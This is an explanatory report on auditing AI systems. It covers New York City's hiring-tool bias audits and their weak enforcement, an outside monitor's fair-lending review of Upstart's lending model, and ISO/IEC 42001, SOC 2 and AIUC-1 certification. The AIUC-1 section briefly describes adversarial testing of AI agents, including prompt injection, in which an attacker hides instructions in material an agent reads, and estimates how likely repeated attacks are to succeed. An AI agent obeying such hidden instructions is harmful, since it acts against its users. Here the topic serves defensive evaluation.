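The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several combined these services. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because an auditor who depends on a client for consulting work has a reason to be lenient. But one interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved their data, which made a better audit possible.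 Both arguments have some force, and a client could get both better data and an independent audit by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to do the audit.

Some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent. That seems to conflict with DCWP's definition of an independent auditor, which excludes anyone who works for the employer during the audit.

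The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that worked on the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party audits that made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues are slightly more positive. They think the law may do some good by making employers measure results and discuss whether they need the tools.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

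When Wright and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no complaints to DCWP under the law. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

The Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be violations, because a missing audit may have a lawful explanation. Even so, the gap is so large that DCWP must have checked much less thoroughly or defined violations much more narrowly.

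DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to a summary from the Comptroller, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants in those cases often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. A system that relies on complaints is therefore likely to miss the employers that disclose the least.

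The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stronger enforcement as a result, but it sells these bias audits and would benefit if employers expected the same.

### Why so few audits are public

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them is probably a large part of the explanation. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software. But the 26 were a small share of the employers the researchers contacted, and some of the 23 may have been right.

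It is also possible that few employers use tools that meet the definition. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite, but much of that software may not score applicants or may have little influence on decisions. Some employers have also stopped using the tools because of the law. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had given them up despite the lack of enforcement. Explanations like these probably do not account for every missing audit, though, because the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at 32 companies.

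Legal risk gives employers a reason to keep an audit private. A ratio below 0.8 on a public website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and federal agencies have offered no protection to employers that publish one. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though the reason may be that it had stopped using the tool.

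Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were publishing mainly favourable results. The later finding that 53% of audits contained a low ratio weakens that suspicion, because many employers and vendors were evidently willing to publish one. It does not rule out selective publication, since the unpublished audits may have been worse. Some interviewees thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below 0.8 for some group.

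The legal risk has also changed since 2024. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, is what these audits measure. Employers may now have less to fear from federal agencies, but private lawsuits continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a court is considering whether a vendor of hiring software can face discrimination claims under state law. If fear of federal agencies was the main reason employers didn't publish audits, more of them are likely to start.

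Weak enforcement makes all of this easier. Until at least mid-2025, employers had little reason to expect a fine, so the possibility of one was unlikely to deter them, even though the maximum of $547,500 a year is more than the $365,000 that the company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case over bias in hiring software.

The most likely explanation is a combination of several of these causes. Employers have a legal reason not to publish, they can usually find an argument that their tools are exempt, and the city has rarely challenged that argument. The evidence doesn't show how many employers fit this description and how many are truly exempt. Finding out would require knowing which tools each employer uses and how much weight its recruiters give them, which job seekers have no way to learn.

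### Enforcement and proposed changes up to December 2026

DCWP is now in a better position to investigate. Sam Levine, who previously worked on enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert dated 17 November, reports that the department has more money and staff, and it advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. This applies to the department's work in general, not just to hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was developing a broader strategy for regulating how AI affects workers and consumers.

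Legislators and researchers have proposed changes to the rules. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes two state bills from March 2024 that proposed yearly public bias audits and notices to applicants and workers. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep every audit in a public archive.

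The researchers' two proposals would remove most of the current uncertainty. An inspector who found an employer using a scoring tool could look for the tool's audit in the register, and a missing entry would be a violation. Under the 2023 definition, the inspector also has to establish how much the score influenced each hiring decision, and the employer may not have recorded that.

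## An outside monitor examines Upstart's lending model

A bias audit under New York's law measures how a tool's results differ between groups, but the auditor does not have to look for a fairer tool. Between 2020 and 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax measured such differences in Upstart's lending model and also looked for a fairer model. Upstart's AI model helps banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In 2021, Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending.

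### The dispute over college data

Upstart's model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. The company says this helps people with short credit histories. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's online quotes. The group requested quotes for a $30,000 loan to a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

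Upstart objected that the group had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months. It said that changes during that time to its model and to the credit report behind the quotes explained about half of the price differences. The group denied that this affected its findings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports, takes no position on the quotes. It reports that Upstart had grouped colleges mainly by the average test scores of incoming students, and that more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of the ranking.

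The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the student group in pressing Upstart to change, and several senators wrote to the company. Upstart stopped using the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so its results don't show how much these changes helped.

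### Who paid and what the monitor could see

The three organisations signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on 1 December. Upstart agreed to pay the monitor, Relman Colfax, up to $1.75 million for its work regardless of its findings, and could not dismiss the firm without good cause. Relman Colfax was a third party in the certifiers' sense. Unlike the auditors of pymetrics and HireVue, it had a mandate that the company's critics had helped to write.

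Upstart had to provide the data and documents needed for the tests, but only as much source code and detail about its algorithms as the monitor considered reasonably necessary. Relman Colfax and its two technical consultants built a copy of the model for experiments and retrained promising versions on Upstart's systems. In the first tests for race, they saw generic labels instead of the variables' real names.

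All three parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor made the final decision on each report. It could not publish Upstart's specific test results. The two advocacy groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform under the fair-lending laws during the agreement, and not to disparage a "no-action letter" from the CFPB. In the letter, the agency stated that it did not intend to act against Upstart over the model. It had issued the latest version of the letter the day before the agreement.

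The first report appeared on 14 April 2021 and announced seven more, the last due in October 2023. Only three followed, on 10 November 2021, 16 September 2022 and 27 March 2024. The agreement allowed for fewer reports if costs passed $600,000 in the first year, which may explain the difference. The safeguards for confidential data also made the testing much slower than a company's internal testing.

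### How the monitor estimated race

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record applicants' race. Upstart estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surnames with home addresses, and the monitor used those estimates. The method starts with the racial mix of people who have the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

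Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share for each group gives two products in the ratio 4 to 1, so the applicant has an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second report, explains that the monitor divided each applicant among groups by estimated probability instead of assigning each person to one group. It counted an applicant with an estimated 80% chance of being Black and 20% chance of being white as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. This keeps people with uncertain estimates in the analysis, but it can blur real differences. If every applicant had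 a 50% chance of belonging to each group, the two groups would show identical approval rates however the lender treated them. Estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use.

New York's rules for hiring tools prohibit auditors from guessing demographics in this way. A lender that followed the same rule could not measure racial disparities in most consumer loans, so an imperfect estimate is probably better than none.

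### Approval rates and prices

For approvals, the monitor used the impact ratio, but it compared each group with a fixed reference group, such as white applicants, instead of the group with the highest selection rate. It investigated any ratio below 0.90, a stricter limit than the 0.80 typically used in hiring. It chose the stricter limit because it considered a fully automated model easier to adjust and retest than most hiring procedures.

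For interest rates, the monitor used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of rates among all applicants. The limit was 0.30. For example, if the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, a gap of more than 1.8 points would exceed the limit.

The monitor did not adjust for credit scores or income, because doing so would have assumed that the existing credit criteria were necessary, and it wanted to find out whether other criteria could work as well. This choice might seem unfair to a lender, since groups differ in their average credit history.

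In data from the first quarter of 2021, the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants was below the limit of 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above the limit. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had favourable ratios. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of the gaps reached 0.30. A New York employer would have had to publish the ratio for Black applicants, but because of the agreement, the public can't tell whether Upstart's was 0.89 or 0.60.

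Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News. By Upstart's own figures for 2022, its model approved 93% more applicants overall and 91% more Black applicants than a hypothetical traditional lending model would have, and at lower interest rates. If these figures are right, many more Black applicants got loans, but their approval rate relative to all applicants hardly changed. Relman Colfax had warned in its first report that a model can widen access for all groups and still leave or worsen a gap between them.

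### Variables that stand in for race, sex or age

Lenders may not use race or a "close proxy" for it as an input. A close proxy is a variable that is useful only or mainly because it reveals the applicant's race. To look for proxies, the monitor trained simple models to predict each borrower's group from Upstart's variables, then compared the predictions with random guesses based on how common each group was. The F1 score combines the share of borrowers assigned to a group who belonged to it with the share of the group's members the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

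| Trait | Random guess | Best model using all of Upstart's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor considered the first two gains too small to matter, but not the gain for age, so it retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. Within each group, a variable can't improve predictions merely by separating old from young. The suspect variables still improved them, which suggests that they were not just proxies for age. But the monitor recommended that Upstart cap some of them, such as graduation year, more tightly.

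These tests examined the model's input variables, so they could not detect a proxy that the model creates internally by combining several harmless inputs, as complex models can. The race labels were also estimates, which makes a real connection harder to find. The results are fairly good evidence that no single variable was a strong proxy for race, but weaker evidence about the model as a whole.

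### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A lending model can have an unlawful disparate impact even if it uses no proxies for protected traits. Under the legal test it used, the monitor first asked whether the model disadvantaged a protected group, then whether the model served a legitimate business need. If both were true, the lender had to adopt any less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would serve the same need with smaller disparities.

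The monitor generated candidate models by removing combinations of variables and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. It rejected candidates that were meaningfully less accurate or that created a new significant disparity for another group. Upstart judges accuracy by a confidential error measure that reflects both defaults and early repayments; lower scores are better. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the two most promising candidates.

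| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error compared with Upstart's model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's model did, so most of its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment. Early repayment costs investors interest, but it doesn't mean a borrower can't afford the loan. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same procedure for future versions.

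### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart accepted most of that procedure but not the standard for deciding whether an alternative was accurate enough. Both sides started from cross-validation, in which Upstart divides its loan records into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and measures its error on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The error varies from part to part, so the average is uncertain.

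An invented example shows how the two sides could read the same results differently:

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of current model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Error of alternative | 484 | 494 | 505 | 516 | 526 | 505 |

The monitor looked at the uncertainty in the current model's average. The standard error here is about 7 points, so the average would fall between roughly 493 and 507 about 68% of the time. The alternative's 505 is within that range. On this view, the lender has already accepted that its own model might perform that badly, so it has little basis for calling the alternative inadequate.

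Upstart compared the models directly on each part, and the alternative was worse every time, by 4 to 6 points. The standard error of the average difference was less than half a point, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate on this kind of data, even though both models' scores vary a lot.

Upstart's comparison is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it removes the variation that affects both. But even a certain difference can be too small to matter. To test whether this one was, the monitor trained a pair of models on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts. The test has weaknesses, since the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove and couldn't run Upstart's full model.

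Upstart also had a business argument. It relies on money from banks and investors, who are sensitive to small errors, and it normally updates its model for a gain of as little as one point. The estimated 3.6% fall in partners' profit under Model 2 supports its concern. But that estimate assumes the current model's predictions are correct, and the monitor found that the model overpredicted defaults.

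Another problem is that the monitor's range shrinks as a lender does more testing and doesn't measure how much accuracy investors could tolerate losing. The range was 10 points with five parts and would have been about 5 with the 15 parts that Upstart normally uses, so Model 2 would only just have passed.

Upstart's standard has a more serious practical drawback. Developers tune a model to score well on their chosen measure, so an alternative designed partly to reduce disparities will usually score a little worse. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), warns that a lender that insists on equal accuracy may "rarely if ever adopt" an alternative, however elaborate the lender's testing. The report acknowledges that a court could still side with Upstart.

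The agreement required alternatives to "maintain" the model's predictiveness but did not define the word. Some lenders avoid arguing over this by setting a limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure. A numerical limit agreed in 2020 would have given both sides less room to disagree once they knew the results.

### What repeated access revealed

A single audit in 2021 would have found the approval gap but no remedy, because the monitor was still searching for one when it published its second report. Repeated measurement also showed that results changed over time. The approval ratio for Hispanic applicants was favourable in early 2021 but unfavourable in Upstart's figures for early 2022, though still above 0.90. The gap in risk scores between Black and white applicants was below the monitor's limit in the first quarter of 2021 and above it in the third, although the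 two reports may not have used the same score.

In April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it also planned to add many new variables to its model, according to RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). The no-action letter required Upstart to report such changes beforehand. The CFPB terminated the letter that June at Upstart's request, which also ended the reporting requirement.

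Even a monitor with continuing access couldn't keep up, as Model 2 shows. The monitor's recommendations about procedure lasted longer. Upstart adopted tests for proxies, tighter caps on variables related to age, and the 0.90 limit as the trigger for a search. It also developed its own search technique, in which a second model detects disparities and helps reduce them in the first. But Upstart planned to use the technique for reducing disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and the monitor did not check how well the technique worked. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but outsiders cannot test that claim without published ratios from before and after.

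### Where the monitor lacked power

Upstart had promised in the agreement to carry out the monitor's recommendations. When it declined the central one, nobody could force it to comply, because the parties had agreed not to go to court over a breach, except to protect confidential reports. The advocacy groups could have ended the agreement and then sued over discrimination, but they would have lost access to the results.

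The monitor's remit covered only the lending model, not Upstart's marketing or its treatment of borrowers after they got a loan. It also left out applicants who failed every partner bank's minimum requirements, although a check for early 2021 found that these requirements barely changed the racial mix. Rejected applicants never received loans, so even full access to Upstart's files could not show whether they would have repaid, and the model's training data would not reveal whether it had wrongly rejected reliable borrowers.

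Upstart proposed a different remedy, a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, whom it would identify by neighbourhood. The monitor and the advocacy groups decided they could not endorse it. The programme might have helped some borrowers sooner than further dispute about accuracy would have, but each partner bank could have chosen whether to take part.

### Federal policy in late 2026

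The dispute over Model 2 mattered because lenders could be liable for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the act does not authorise such claims. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which opposes the rule, says it removed a standard dating from 1977 and links the change to an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement. Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

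The rule gives lenders less reason to pay someone to look for a less discriminatory but slightly less accurate model if the CFPB will not penalise them for keeping the old one. Advocacy groups also have less leverage than they had over Upstart in 2020. The rule also makes special credit programmes harder to run, because it restricts for-profit lenders' use of traits such as race to decide who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

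Some legal risk remains. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, and a CFPB rule cannot change that. Leung (2026), a writer on compliance, reports that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York also recognise disparate impact. Intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere, so lenders still have reason to test for proxies.

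Banks also need to know whether a model works, regardless of disparate impact law. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating models. It called for review by people independent of the developers and for monitoring after launch, including for models bought from vendors. This review overlaps with the monitor's work on accuracy, but a validator could complete it without comparing approval rates by race.

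Demand is therefore likely to shift from searches for alternatives to checks of accuracy and proxies. The shift may be smaller for companies like Upstart, which uses a common model for many banks. To limit its legal risk in New York or California, Upstart has to test the same model it uses in states with weaker rules.

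## Certificates for AI management and AI agents

Relman Colfax spent more than three years on one lending model. Most companies that want outside approval for their AI choose something quicker that they can show to every customer, such as a certificate. Certification is a body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. Accountants offer a similar service called attestation, which is a signed opinion on a company's claim about its own controls.

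A business buying AI software in the United States may come across three such documents.

| Document | What the assessor examines | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its work on AI | The organisation has the processes the standard requires and follows them |
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over a service, always including security | The controls suited their purpose and, in the fuller type of report, worked throughout a stated period |
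| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | The agent and its controls met the standard's requirements when the assessors examined them |

Of the three documents, only AIUC-1 requires outside assessors to test how the AI behaves. A company can hold either of the other two even if its system is inaccurate, unfair or unsafe.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a 51-page standard intended for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). ISO calls it the first international standard for an "AI management system", which means the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to direct its work on AI.

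The standard requires the organisation's leaders to adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. Staff must then assess the risks of their AI systems, choose how to treat those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The standard also requires internal audits, regular management reviews, and corrections when something goes wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls, and three of them closely match the Playbook's examples of auditability. They require documentation of how the organisation designed and developed a system, a process for recording where data came from, and event logs, at least while the system is in use. But an organisation can leave out controls if it justifies doing so in a "statement of applicability", which also lists the controls it has chosen. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the organisation left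 out logging.

The standard also lets the organisation set its own pass marks. Suppose the vendor of the shoe shop's refund assistant requires it to follow the refund policy in 90% of test cases, and it scores 91%. The vendor has set a criterion, run the test and kept the result, so it may well conform to ISO/IEC 42001, even though the shop's claim of more than 99% would be false.

### From scope to certificate

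The vendor first chooses the scope. If it also sells a tool that flags customers for fraud, it can seek certification for the refund assistant alone. The certificate states the scope, but a badge on the vendor's website may not, and readers can easily assume that the certification covers everything the company makes. Public notices can be very general. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a notice from a maker of customer-service software, says that certification demonstrates use of the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". That phrase describes the purpose of the controls and isn't a finding about any particular product.

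The certification body then reviews the vendor's policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability and internal audit results to decide whether the vendor is ready for the main audit. A vendor that has never done an internal audit would usually have to do one first.

In the main audit, the assessors visit the vendor, in person or by video, to check whether staff do what the documents say. They interview people and sample records. For example, they might pick six of the 40 changes the vendor made to the assistant last year and ask for the test results that the vendor's procedure requires.

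A small sample can easily miss problems. If the vendor had skipped the tests for four of the 40 changes, the chance that a random sample of six includes none of those four is

(34 × 33 × 32 × 31) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.51

The assessors would therefore miss the problem about half the time. They would catch it more often if they looked at all 40 changes or chose the riskiest ones, but both options take more time or judgement.

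Assessors record any departure from the standard as a nonconformity. One missing test record would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the vendor could still be certified if it had a credible plan to fix the cause. If the vendor had no procedure for testing changes, the nonconformity would be major, and the certification body would have to confirm the correction before issuing a certificate. People who did not take part in the audit make the final certification decision.

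The certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body checks part of the management system in a surveillance visit at least once a year and carries out a fuller audit before renewal. A new version of the refund assistant does not invalidate the certificate, because the certificate concerns how the vendor handles changes. A company that updates its software every week therefore does not need an audit for each update, but a valid certificate may predate the system a customer is using by two years or more.

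### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Any firm can issue certificates, so buyers need a way to judge the firm. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies, usually one main body per country, inspect certifiers' files and watch some of their audits. The British certifier BSI says in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that it was the first body accredited for this standard by UKAS, the British accreditor. The Dutch accreditor has also accredited it.

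Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems. It forbids a certifier from consulting on a management system that it certifies. The certified company still pays the certifier, so the arrangement meets the certifiers' definition of a third party but not the stricter academic one.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is meant to make these bodies competent and their audits consistent, and accreditors can use it as their criteria. An experienced auditor of office security may know how to sample records but not how to recognise a useless test of a language model. For the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, no finished international standard covered the additional competence that AI audits need. In *ISO 42001 explained*, the German certifier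 DQS describes accreditation for this work as still under construction.

A buyer should therefore check who accredited the certifier and when. An unaccredited certifier may have done careful work, but nobody outside the certifier has checked it.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Licensed, independent accountants use the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria to assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others.

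The result is a report, not a certificate. The company describes its system and claims that its controls meet the criteria, and the accountant gives an opinion on that claim. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

Companies usually share these reports only with customers, often under a confidentiality agreement. OneMeta, a small company that sells AI translation software, published its Type 2 report, so outsiders can read what the auditor examined.

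| | Inside the auditor's scope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The Verbum Suite, as OneMeta describes it | Any other product, and any part missing from the description |
| Period | 1 August to 31 October 2024 | All other dates |
| Criteria | Security | Availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy |
| Controls | Their design and whether they worked | Controls that OneMeta did not state |
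| Conclusion | Reasonable assurance that OneMeta met its service commitments and system requirements, judged by the security criteria | Whether the translations are correct |

If the software had translated "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" in a medical meeting that September, the auditor's report could still be entirely accurate, because a wrong translation isn't a security failure.

OneMeta could also have asked for processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. That would have come closer to assessing translation quality, but the criteria mainly concern whether a system meets specifications that the company writes. Sensiba, an accounting firm, says in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports were not designed to validate an AI system's accuracy or check it for bias. Sensiba has an interest in saying so, because it sells an alternative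 in which an accountant carries out specific tests agreed with the client, but the scope of OneMeta's report supports the point. A weakness of this alternative is that the client helps choose the tests, as pymetrics did.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and is taking comments on new Trust Services Criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed changes to the rules for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For AI products, the description may matter as much as the criteria, because a customer can't tell whether the auditor looked at an outside model if the company doesn't mention using one.

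The accountants' underlying attestation standards may change too. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) describes a February 2026 draft with stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment. By late August, the AICPA had not issued a final version.

### AIUC-1 and tests of agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as issuing refunds or editing files, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads its output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 for these systems. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the company offering the agent must log the system's processes, actions and outputs, where the law permits, to support audits and incident investigations. Of the three documents, AIUC-1 most closely matches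 the Playbook's examples of logging.

Certification has two parts. Assessors audit the company's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent fail. Different firms may do the two parts. The British certifier BSI offers only the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The US audit firm Schellman says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

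KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained a certificate for its aIQ Capture agent. CFO Dive reports that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered invented statements ("hallucinations"), high-risk subjects, harmful content, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

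This is evidence about the agent's behaviour, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not provide. KPMG also has one of those certificates, from November 2025. Under the rule of three used for the refund logs, 900 tests without a serious failure give a rough upper bound of 3/900, or about 0.33%, on the rate of serious failures. If the tests were divided evenly among the four subjects, each would have had 225, and the bound for each would be about 1.3%.

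These bounds apply only to requests like the ones the testers sent. They provide less assurance about security than about ordinary use, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose prompt injection succeeded 0.3% of the time, a rate that 900 tests of that attack without a single success could not rule out. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

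Companies sometimes claim more than the tests can support. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The assessor, Schellman, could establish that the agents met the standard's requirements during the assessment. Whether they operate safely at an accounting firm also depends on what that firm lets them do and who checks their work.

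### Who checks the AIUC-1 assessors

AIUC wrote its scheme's standard and, according to the security specialist Zeltser, also accredits the auditors. Schellman says AIUC's team also looks for gaps in a client's controls and helps close them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 would not allow a certifier to advise a client in this way about a management system it was certifying.

There is some separation of roles, because a different firm audits the controls. Schellman (2026) became the first such auditor in February. AIUC also watches new auditors at work before it fully accredits them. Sensiba first received provisional status, which leads to an audit that AIUC witnesses, and Sensiba (2026) had full accreditation by 4 November. But no national accreditor oversees AIUC as UKAS oversees BSI. AIUC benefits when more companies seek certificates, so it has some reason to keep the standard achievable.

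Certified companies also help shape the standard. KPMG, for example, said it would join AIUC's consortium of more than 250 security leaders who contribute to it. This arrangement is common, and industry experts also sit on ISO's committees. It would be more worrying if certified companies could vote down a test that their own agents had failed.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, added AIUC-1 to STAR, its public registry of technology providers, so buyers now have at least one place to look up the certificates. A registry makes false claims of certification easier to catch, but buyers still need to know which agent and version the assessors tested.

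### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a combined product. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The product is still a pilot, so there is little evidence yet of how well the combination works. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

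Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense in principle. A SOC 2 report can show that a company controlled access to its systems for months, but its criteria weren't designed for risks specific to agents. AIUC-1's tests address those risks, but they capture the agent's behaviour only at the time of testing. If a company released a new version of its agent every month, an annual test would cover one of the year's 12 versions, and quarterly tests would cover four. The other eight would reach customers without an outside test, unless an important change triggered an extra one.

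Desai, whose firm sells these audits, warns that a customer may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. She also argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Her argument is about the September 2026 White House accord, which does not define who qualifies as an auditor. The same argument applies equally to AIUC, which helps clients close gaps and also runs the certification scheme.

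### Which Playbook outcomes ISO/IEC 42001 covers

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches each outcome in its AI framework with parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk does not match the Playbook's individual questions to the standard. These are its entries for the four outcomes with audit questions and for MEASURE 1.3, which concerns internal experts or independent assessors.

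| NIST outcome | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 (supplier risks) | Allocation of responsibilities; suppliers |
| MAP 4.1 (risks of components) | The organisation's context; AI policy; responsible use; intended use |
| MAP 4.2 (controls for components) | Technical documentation; information for users; suppliers |
| MAP 5.1 (likelihood and size of impacts) | Risk assessment; impact assessment process |
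| MEASURE 1.3 (regular assessments) | Risk assessment; internal audit programme; impact assessments |

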